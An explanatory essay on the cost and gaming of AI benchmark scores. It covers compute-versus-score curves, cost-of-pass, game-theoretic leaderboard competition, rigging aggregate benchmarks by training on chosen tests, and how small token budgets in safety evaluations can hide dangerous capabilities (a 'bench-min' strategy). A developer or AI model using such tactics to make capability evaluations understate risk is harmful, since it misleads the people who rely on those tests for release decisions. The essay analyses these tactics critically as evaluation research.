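A benchmark run is a one-off expense. Augment paid to run its method on 500 issues to get a score, but offering the method as a product would have meant paying to run it on every customer request. A method can therefore be worth paying for at a launch even if it would be a waste of money afterwards.

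Even a very expensive evaluation run costs little compared with training a frontier model. Hugging Face puts that training cost at $50 million to $100 million, so the larger o3 run would add less than 1% at list price. Universities and small companies can find evaluations harder to afford. One evaluation on PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500. OpenAI, which created the benchmark, also built a version at less than half the price because many groups could not afford the original.

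Hugging Face argues that leaderboards reward waste when they leave out cost, since a competitor can rationally keep adding tokens until the score goes up. It cites CLEAR, a study that tested six agents on 300 business tasks. The most accurate configurations cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as efficient alternatives with comparable performance.

### The price of one more point

The o3 preview is one of the few cases with enough public data to estimate what a point costs. ARC Prize tested it at two levels of compute, and the score rose by 11.8 points for 172 times the compute. Two results can't reveal the shape of a curve, but a common assumption is that the score rises by the same amount each time the compute is multiplied by ten. On that assumption, the gain per tenfold increase is

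11.8 / log₁₀(172) ≈ 5.3 points

and each further point multiplies the budget by 10^(1/5.3), or about 1.55.

The smaller run cost $2,680 at list price. The first extra point would have added about $1,500 to that, and the last point needed to reach 87.5% would have added about $160,000. Reaching 88.5% would have cost another $250,000. The test set had 100 puzzles, so each point is one puzzle.

These numbers are rough. Each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, and on the public puzzles the gain was smaller, about 4.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. A straight line also can't continue past 100%. If the score follows an S-shaped logistic curve instead, going from 87.5% to 88.5% takes about 1.8 times as many tokens.

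A developer could also wait for cheaper models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold with one outlier excluded. If ARC-AGI prices fell at those rates, a fixed budget would buy 1.55 times as much after five to seven weeks. Paying for the extra point now therefore makes sense mainly for a developer that wants to reach that score first.

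### Where extra compute stops helping

The most systematic evidence on the returns to extra compute comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with the same harness. They gave each attempt between 5 million and 30 million tokens, summarised old material when the conversation grew too long, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. The software reported whether each answer was correct in half the attempts, and confirmed only that it had saved the answer in the other half. The researchers ran five attempts at each task in each condition.

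McFadyen and colleagues compared the results with what the same attempts had achieved when a typical published evaluation would have stopped. The last column below converts their average gains into points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
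| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The paper describes both coding benchmarks as having little left to gain beyond typical budgets, but they differ in the last column. The gain on Terminal-Bench was small mainly because the budget grew by only 37%. SWE-bench Pro gained much less even though its budget nearly doubled. On HealthBench, using 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

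McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as levelled off if, at the end of the tested range, it was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase. By this rule, all six models had levelled off on HealthBench within the typical budget, but all six were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. The paper also includes older data on 71 hacking challenges, in which none of the ten models tested had levelled off with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

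A developer can't expect all of these gains on a leaderboard, because the study counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

The score also depends on how a developer divides the tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget among ten separate attempts raised the average success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%, again counting a question as solved if any attempt was correct. On FrontierMath it raised the rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse than with one long attempt. Longer tasks take a lot of work to solve, so ten short attempts can all run out of tokens before any succeeds. On SWE-bench Pro, splitting helped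 only above about 23 million tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns from additional inference tokens among the models released in every half-year he examined. In most periods, the run with the most tokens did not have the highest score. More training compute helped at any number of tokens. Models that needed 111,300 inference tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond were trained with about ten times as much compute as models that needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many tokens. A developer that expects to answer many questions may therefore do better to spend the money on training.

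### The cost of a correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a measure that combines price and accuracy. If one attempt at a problem costs C and succeeds with probability R, the expected cost of getting a correct answer is

cost-of-pass = C / R

If an attempt costs 10 cents and works a quarter of the time, the cost-of-pass is 40 cents, because a success takes four attempts on average. If a model can never solve the problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite. The frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest figure among the available models and a human expert.

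The smaller o3 run cost about $35 per puzzle solved, and the larger one cost about $5,200. The 11.8 additional puzzles the larger run solved cost about $38,000 each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

Erol and colleagues tested majority votes among three and four answers on six benchmarks, using six models from 2024 that had no special reasoning training. Voting did not lower the frontier cost-of-pass on any benchmark, and it could not have. A vote among k answers costs k times as much as one answer but is at most k times as likely to be right, because it can be right only if at least one of the answers is.

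Voting can still be useful, because it is meant for buyers who can't recognise a correct answer. Cost-of-pass assumes that the buyer can recognise one and then stop paying, so it is a better guide for coding than for questions that nobody can easily check.

Other methods did lower the cost. Having a model criticise and revise its own answer cut it by about 25% on GPQA Diamond but did not reduce it on the four mathematics tests. Having the model estimate how many tokens it needed and keep to that budget cut the cost on all six benchmarks, by between 0.2% and 67%. New models also lowered costs. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the frontier cost-of-pass halved every 2.6 months on a set of competition mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024.

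### What a top rank is worth

A developer that pays far more for an answer than any customer would must expect some benefit from the score itself. There is evidence of such benefits, but the value of a high rank is hard to separate from the value of a good model.

Poetiq, the start-up that led ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, is probably the best example. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq's harness overtook Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had scored 45% at $77.16 per problem. At Poetiq's price of about $31 per problem, all 120 semi-private tasks would have cost about $3,700. Less than two months later, Poetiq (2026) announced that it had raised $45.8 million, in a press release whose headline included the benchmark result. One of the lead investors called it "remarkable" that a team of six had topped ARC-AGI within six months of launching.

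The $3,700 excludes the cost of developing the system, although Poetiq's co-chief executive Shumeet Baluja said the company had produced its specialised ARC agents "in a matter of hours". The investors may also have had other reasons, such as the founders' experience. SiliconANGLE's *Poetiq nabs $45.8M in seed funding for its LLM-enhancing ‘meta-system’* (2026) notes that both founders had come from Google DeepMind, and Baluja had spent 21 years at Google.

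The effect on a large company is harder to isolate. Gemini 3 quickly took first place on Chatbot Arena after its launch on 18 November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that Wall Street analysts were talking about a new leader in AI. Richardson's *Google roars back* reports that the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, reached a record the next day. But Google also added the model to its search engine at launch, and Newsio (2025) notes that Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway had just disclosed a stake in Alphabet.

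Usage data suggest that developers benefit from being near the top, even if they aren't first. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) matched Arena ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader processed 70% of the tokens. That is a wide band, since a model 150 points behind would win about 30% of its battles with the leader. The figures can't show whether customers chose these models because of their ratings or because they worked well.

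Some users say rankings influence them only modestly. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all eight computer science researchers interviewed distrusted leaderboards but used them as a rough way to narrow their options. Colleagues had more influence on their choice of model. Researchers in language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the top systems, while those in several neighbouring fields did not.

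First place has a more direct cash value on prediction markets, where people bet on which company or model will lead Chatbot Arena at the end of the month. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists monthly trading volumes for two of these markets, Polymarket and Kalshi. Polymarket's volume peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and totaled about $202 million in the 15 months to October 2026. Kalshi's total was about $12 million. According to Struct, even the contract on whether the Chinese delivery company Meituan would have the best model at the end of January 2026 attracted 551 traders and $258,000 in volume.

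In these markets, a bet on the company that finishes second pays nothing, and a tiny difference in score can decide the winner. Polymarket's December 2026 rules break ties in rank by unrounded Arena score, then by alphabetical order of company name. The winnings go to traders, not developers, and trading volume overstates how much anyone stood to win because it counts every trade. The markets show how closely people watch first place, but not how much it earns the developer.

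### The leaderboard as a game

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, use game theory to study how far developers will go for a higher rank. In their model, each developer has a system of a certain underlying quality and can raise its score by training it specifically for the benchmark. The developer's payoff is

payoff = reward for its rank − cost of its benchmark-specific training

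The reward for a high rank includes anything the rank brings, such as customers or publicity. The overtaking cost is the least a developer must spend to pass the system ranked just above its own. Overtaking is worthwhile when this cost is less than the difference between the rewards for the two ranks.

Suppose first place is worth $10 million and second place $4 million. Company A has the better model, but company B could pass it with $1 million of special training.

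1. At first neither company trains for the benchmark. B spends $1 million to gain $6 million, and takes the lead.
2. A can retake the lead for less than B spent, because its model is better to begin with. It does so.
3. The companies keep outbidding each other until B would have to spend more than $6 million to lead. B is then better off spending nothing and accepting second place.
4. With B out of the race, A can also stop spending and still come first. But then B can overtake it for $1 million again.

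At every step, one of the companies would do better by changing its plan. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no company would do better by changing its plan alone. Chen and colleagues proved that the only possible equilibrium in their game is one in which nobody trains for the benchmark and the models rank in order of quality. If any developer could profit by overtaking a rival from that position, the game has no equilibrium.

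The danger therefore comes from large differences in reward between neighbouring ranks. (Two introductory passages in the paper attribute the danger to small differences, which contradicts the theorem.) If only the winner is rewarded, developers have a strong incentive to compete for first place. If rewards decline gradually, each step up is worth less and may not justify the compute it requires. Close scores make the problem worse because overtaking a rival takes less compute.

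The theorem covers only developers that each choose a definite amount of training. It does not rule out an equilibrium in which they choose amounts at random. The model also assumes that developers know the quality of one another's systems and all choose their effort at the same time.

The theorem also does not apply directly to inference compute, because the effort it describes is training. Comparing the cost of overtaking a rival with the reward still makes sense for sampling or harness work, but the theorem's assumption that the better model stays ahead when both developers make the same effort may not hold. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, for example, changed places on MMLU when both switched from single answers to Google's voting method.

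Noise further reduces the compute needed to overtake a rival. The game treats scores as exact, so a developer can climb only by improving its score on the benchmark. On a real leaderboard, it can also rerun the benchmark and hope to score higher by chance. Suppose a system's true score is 2 points below the rival's published score, and its results have a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run. It has a 16% chance of beating the rival's score on any one run, and an 82% chance of doing so at least once in ten. Overtaking the rival then takes about six benchmark runs on average, with no improvement to the system.

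*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and found that on 12 of them, the data could not separate the leader from at least one other model. Correcting for the luck that helps a model reach first place lowered the leader's score by more than 1 percentage point on seven of the 14.

### Giving every model the same training

Chen and colleagues recommend tune-before-test, a method from earlier research. Before the evaluation, the organisers train every submitted model on the same small set of task examples. Because training for a benchmark has diminishing returns, models that have already had some gain little from this extra round. The shared training therefore largely cancels the head start of a developer that prepared in secret, and the developer would have to spend much more on preparation to gain a further advantage.

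To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers trained five versions of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They measured accuracy over 3,000 training steps of eight examples each and fitted a curve to each model's results. The easiest change in the ranking would have taken 18 extra steps without shared training, compared with 384,668 after 3,000 shared steps.

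The second number is about 128 times the length of the actual training, so it depends on the fitted curves holding far beyond the data. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. At 500 shared steps, for example, the curves imply that the 7-billion-parameter model would have needed 5,890 steps to match the largest model's accuracy.

Tune-before-test would be hard to apply to most of the cases in the table. Organisers can train an open model themselves, but they would need the developer's cooperation to train a closed one. Training also costs money, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it blurs the difference between what a model can already do and how well it adapts. On ARC-AGI-3, practice on similar games would defeat the benchmark's purpose. The method also would not stop a developer from sampling more answers after the shared training. To prevent that, organisers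 would need to fix the number of attempts or limit the inference budget.

### A more crowded top

Overtaking has probably become easier on Chatbot Arena, because the leading models are closer together. Raman and colleagues studied 422 models from 59 organisations and found that, between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage shrank by 53% over the 10th-ranked model and by 66% over the 50th. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold, so the gaps did not narrow simply because the leading companies had released more models.

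Developers also improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Arena publishes separate ratings for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. If a developer trailed the best rival by 10 points more in one category than in another, its next release typically gained 4.8 points more in that category. Some of this could be chance, since a model with an unluckily low rating will tend to be followed by one with a higher rating, but the researchers' checks suggest that noise does not explain all of it. They do not claim that the leaderboard caused the improvement.

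In the game that Chen and colleagues describe, closer ratings would strengthen the incentive to train for the test. But between January 2025 and August 2026, OpenRouter customers also spread their business more widely. The effective number of developers they used, a measure that gives more weight to those with larger shares, rose 2.7-fold. If a model in fifth place can attract plenty of customers, moving up to fourth is worth less effort.

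Raman and colleagues analyse a game they designed, in which developers care about the share of comparisons they win instead of their rank. A slightly better model then earns a slightly higher reward, with no jump when it passes a rival. This game has a stable outcome if the returns to investment diminish quickly enough. Each developer still invests in its models, but none has a reason to spend more just to move up one place.

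## What leaderboard scores still show about general capability

A developer that samples many answers or tunes a harness can get a score that its customers will never match at ordinary prices, in which case the leaderboard overstates what the system can do for them. Leaderboards can also understate capability, sometimes for the same model, because many evaluations stop a model after a small budget and give it no credit for tasks it would have solved with more time.

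### Progress at a fixed price

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, asked how much of the recent rise in benchmark scores was associated with higher spending. They multiplied Epoch AI's count of the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged. The prices came from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website from April 2024 to November 2025. A model whose price changed counts more than once, so GPQA-Diamond has 138 data points for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified has only 21.

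The paper measures progress in log-odds, which for a score of p is ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. Gundlach and colleagues then fitted two equations to each benchmark:

log-odds of score = a + b × time

log-odds of score = a + c × time + d × log(price)

Here b is the yearly rate of progress when prices are free to change, and c is the rate among models that cost the same to run. If c is much smaller than b, much of the progress came with higher prices. The main sample contains only models whose scores no cheaper model matched at the time.

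| Benchmark | Data points | Yearly progress, any price (b) | Yearly progress, same price (c) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| Mock AIME problems | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

On GPQA-Diamond, a score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the first rate, but only to 66% at the second, so about half of the measured progress was associated with higher prices. The share was much smaller for mathematics and coding, possibly because reinforcement learning made models better at these tasks without directly raising the cost of running them. The coding estimate is very uncertain because it comes from 13 data points.

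This is weaker evidence of bought points than it first appears. A model costs more to test if it reasons for longer or is larger, and a larger model may be better at everything. The effect also disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the seven record-setting scores on GPQA-Diamond, where the rate of progress was 1.00 with or without the price in the equation. Seven is a small number, but these are the scores that top a leaderboard, and the "half" does not clearly apply to them.

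The price of reaching a given score also fell, by about 5-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 12-fold a year on the mock AIME. At those rates, a score that costs ten times too much today would become affordable in about 17 months on GPQA-Diamond and 11 months on the mock AIME. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers used larger models and longer reasoning to reach higher scores.

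### Rigging a benchmark with many tests

Many leaderboards combine a large number of tests into one ranking, which should limit what a developer can gain by preparing for a few of them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much protection this gives. The paper treats a leaderboard as an election, with models as candidates and tests as voters who rank them. Training a model on one test's data is then like bribing one voter to move that model to the top of the ballot without reordering the others. Election theorists call this shift bribery.

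The number of subject scores a developer has to inflate to take the lead depends on how the leaderboard combines the results. Suppose a benchmark averages the scores on 57 subjects, and a model averages 70% while the leader averages 75%. To pass the leader, the model needs more than 5 × 57 = 285 additional points in total. If it scores 40% on each of its five worst subjects, and training on the test data would raise those scores to 100%, it would gain 60 points per subject, or 300 in total, which is enough to pass the leader.

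Gordienko and colleagues compared this rule with three others. A leaderboard can rank models by their median score. It can use pairwise majority, under which the winner must do at least as well as each rival on at least half the tests. Or it can use mean win rate, which works out the share of models that a model equals or beats on each test and averages those shares. The table shows how many tests a typical model would have to train on to reach first place:

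| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate because a perfect score on a test counts no more than a narrow win. But adding or removing other models can change the order of the top two, and mean win rate is also sensitive to small changes in scores. For these reasons HELM, the evaluation project that produced the MMLU results, used average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

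A typical model on these leaderboards is far from first place, but a model near the top could get there by training on fewer of the tests. When models are ranked by average score, 3 of the 22 on MMLU could have come first by training on five subjects or fewer. The calculation also assumes the best case for a cheating developer, with a perfect score on every test it trains on and no loss on the others. Gordienko and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of tests to target is NP-hard when models are ranked by mean win rate, so no known method is fast for every possible leaderboard. This offers little protection in practice, because ordinary software found the exact answer for both leaderboards they studied.

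A special harness or extra samples can produce a small lead in the average score by raising results on a few tests, but they can't easily produce a large lead across most of the tests.

### What a small budget can hide

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that a single score does not show how capable a model is or how dangerous it could be. Brown wants evaluators to publish performance as a curve against compute. The problem gets worse as models become able to use longer runs. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), slides for a Stanford course, Brown says that o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while systems built around the models of 2026 can run for days or weeks. A compute budget that was ample for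 o1 could stop a newer system early in its run.

The argument matters most for safety tests. Before releasing a model, developers check whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and they may delay the release if it crosses a set threshold. Brown says that these tests typically have budgets under $100, while a determined government could easily spend $10 million. Going from $100 to $10 million takes five tenfold increases. The o3 preview gained about 5 points on ARC-AGI-1 per tenfold increase, and at that rate the larger budget would add about 26 points, though no one knows whether scores would keep rising that far.

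A developer could test a model with a small token budget to make it look harmless enough to release. The newsletter article *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* repeats a commentator's name for this, a "bench-min" strategy. The article suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was still improving when its token budget ran out in one published comparison, and might have matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with more tokens. It gives no evidence that OpenAI chose the budget to make the model look harmless. It also quotes Brown asking, "at what inference budget should safety evaluations be run?"

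Brown proposes estimating high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets. According to the slides, this is difficult for very long tasks because the only way to be sure how a model behaves after a month is to run it for a month.

Brown also argues, as Greenblatt did in 2024, that expensive runs give advance warning, because a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. At the 5- to 10-fold yearly price falls that Gundlach and colleagues summarise, that 10,000-fold drop would take four to six years. The price of achieving a particular result can fall much faster, as it did in 2025 for the o3 preview's score on ARC-AGI-1, but Brown's example is best read as an illustration of how quickly prices could change, not as a typical rate.

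### Three ways to compare score curves

A curve contains more information than a score, but people who choose between models often want a single number. There are several ways to get one, and they can disagree. Suppose that two AI systems and a group of human experts work on the same tasks, with these invented results:

| Budget per task | System A | System B | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
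| $1 | 50% | 35% | 0% |
| $10 | 55% | 50% | 20% |
| $100 | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| $1,000 | 65% | 80% | 90% |

Most leaderboards report roughly the score a model gets at a fixed level of spending. Model A leads model B by 15 points at $1 per task but trails it by 15 at $1,000. Their scores are equal at about $32, so which model ranks higher depends on the budget chosen.

Expenditure at a fixed score is the least money needed for a system to reach a target score. System A reaches 50% for $1, while System B needs $10. At a target of 65% the order reverses, with B needing $100 and A $1,000. This measure suits a buyer who knows how good the work has to be. It is undefined for a system that can't reach the target at any price.

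The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which a system does at least as well as people with the same budget. If the curves are straight between the rows of the table, with budgets on a logarithmic scale, A's horizon is about $150 and B's is about $320. The measure takes account of the whole curve, but it requires measuring what people achieve at each budget, which is expensive. It also stops working once a system beats people at every budget.

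### When a score is too high or too low

A score measured with little compute is a reasonable summary of a model's ability when more compute barely raises it, as with the medical conversations in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. It understates the model's ability when the score is still rising with compute, as on that study's hacking challenges, and somebody has a reason to pay for more and can recognise a correct answer. Even a method that fails 99 times in 100 may be useful to an attacker, who can tell whether a break-in worked, but a patient asking for medical advice has no such check.

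A score overstates a model's capability when the extra points depend on something the user won't have. This might be the benchmark's own grading tests, a harness built for those tasks, or a variant that the developer never releases, such as Meta's experimental Llama 4 model. If the extra points depend only on money, the score is accurate only for users willing to pay.

On the ARC-AGI tests, the o3 preview's best score overstated the ability of the model OpenAI later sold. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the Standard harness understated what Astra could do with its own memory tools.

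### How well benchmarks agree

Even a score achieved on a fair budget might not predict how well a model does other kinds of work. Researchers can check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. For the main tests, Zhu used the 96 entries that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, which covered science, coding, long documents, following instructions and simulated paid work. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single weighted combination of the 12 scores, the first principal component, accounted for 79.4% of the variation between entries.

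Other analyses give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, although its data also came from Artificial Analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an exception, with almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But some correlations in that paper are based on as few as five models.

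Part of the common factor is that newer models are better at most things. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the factor's variation. Another part may come from compute, because Zhu counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate entries, and a higher setting often raises many scores at once.

Zhu also tested whether four benchmarks of paid work measure a distinct capability, and found that they did not form a separate factor. Zhu then hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks, using either a single general index or three factors. With the methods that predicted best, using three factors instead of the single index reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. With methods based on decision trees, the single index did better. The scores may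 reflect more than one capability, but the general one explains most of what they have in common.

Because benchmark scores share a strong common factor, a large lead on one benchmark is good evidence of a lead on another, but a small lead is weak evidence. Suppose scores on two benchmarks each have a standard deviation of 20 points across models and a correlation of 0.79, and follow a normal distribution. A model that leads another by 20 points on the first benchmark has about an 82% chance of leading on the second. With a lead of 1 point, the chance is 52%. These correlations come from an outside organisation that tests all models in the same way, so a point gained with a special harness or 64 samples is likely to carry over less well.

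### Rankings after equal preparation

Benchmarks disagree partly because developers prepare each model better for some of them than for others. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes training on the test's actual questions, which is cheating, from training on the test task, which is not. A developer trains on the test task when it uses knowledge of a benchmark to prepare a model, for example by including many questions of the same type in the training data. This can put a worse model ahead of a better one that was trained less on the task.

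Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed much of this difference by giving every model the same training before each test. Chen and colleagues recommend the same method, which they call tune-before-test, to weaken the incentive to train for a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of each of 61 open models for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's training questions. They then compared the rankings of the 1,464 trained models with those of the originals.

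Kendall's τ measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. With equal preparation, the average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. One of the largest changes was on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

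Before the extra training, even similar benchmarks often ranked models differently. The rank correlation (τ) between the two mathematics tests was only 0.55 before the training and 0.84 after it. After the training, one component accounted for 86% of the variation in all the scores, so much of the models' apparent talent for particular subjects may have come from practice.

The models in the experiment had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks where the training had odd effects, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. The results may not hold for the largest commercial models or for long tasks with tools. They also describe what a model could do after training, so a customer who uses a model as it comes may care more about the original scores.

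*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a version that needs no training questions. It uses reinforcement learning at test time to familiarize each model with the task. This brought the model rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, closer together and left rankings that already agreed largely unchanged.

### How researchers use the rankings

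One of the eight researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* called a leaderboard ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space". Seven of the eight tried models on their own work before choosing one, and several stopped looking once they found one that was good enough.

Only three of the eight interviewees described using a leaderboard to narrow their choice, though the paper presents all eight as people who distrust leaderboards but use them anyway. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. The interviewer had shown them examples, so some of their views were probably first impressions.

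All eight participants preferred rankings based on human votes to fixed benchmarks, partly because they found the votes easier to understand. One found a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU meaningless. Five also knew that people could manipulate votes. Seven wanted leaderboards to show cost, which was the most common request, five wanted separate scores for different kinds of task, and some wanted confidence intervals. The study shows that some researchers hold these views but not how common the views are, because it had only eight participants, mostly doctoral students and recruited largely through one Canadian university.

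### What the remedies fix

Publishing score against cost would give those researchers what they asked for, and would show when a lead comes from a larger budget. ARC Prize already does this. But the estimated price of a run can change later, as it did for the o3 preview, so evaluators should publish token counts as well. Score-cost curves are also expensive to produce. Testing 100 tasks at $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 each would cost $111,100, with the $1,000 runs making up 90% of the total. And the whole curve is too high if the developer has tuned its harness to the test.

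Fixed budgets are cheaper and let small teams compete, as the ARC Prize contests on Kaggle show. A low limit can also keep a test useful for longer, because fewer models reach 100%. But the limit may favour one system over another, and it can hide dangerous capabilities. Equal token limits can also result in unequal budgets, because some models cost much more per token. For safety tests, the limit should depend on what an attacker could spend, even if that means estimating part of the curve of score against spending.

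Disclosing the number of attempts, the harness and the reasoning setting takes very little effort, and would have made the comparisons in the Gemini Ultra and Grok 3 launches much harder to misread. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards for professional work, is a good example of what a table can show. For banking, law and consulting tasks, it lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%, each with its reasoning setting and a margin of nearly 5 points. Readers can see that the order of these two could easily be luck. If the margins are 95% intervals, the lead of almost 10 points over fifth place is probably real.

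Disclosure relies on developers to be honest and on readers to check. OpenAI's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from a documented harness, but news outlets still compared it with a score from a different one. A margin of error also leaves out runs or variants the developer tried but did not publish. Arena could reveal the number of private variants because it runs the tests itself, but when a company tests its own model, usually only the company knows how many it tried.

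Independent runs prevent a developer from choosing the most flattering result and allow every model to be tested with the same software. That software can still suit some models better than others, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Arena and ARC Prize, which run independent tests, also get some of their money from the companies they test. An outside tester can check that a score is real but can't see whether the developer trained its model for that kind of task.

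Hidden tasks protect against memorised answers and against harnesses that contain solutions to particular problems, but they don't stop developers from using extra samples to raise scores. Developers can also practise on tasks of the same type, and repeated scoring gradually reveals information about the hidden set. Writing new tasks fixes leaks for a while, but scores on the new version can't be compared with old ones unless somebody pays to retest the older models.

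New tests also have to be worth doing well on. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but well understood, while creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier is harder. Tests also become outdated quickly. Artificial Analysis now lists 14 as legacy evaluations, including GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and at least three others from the 12 that Zhu analysed in July.
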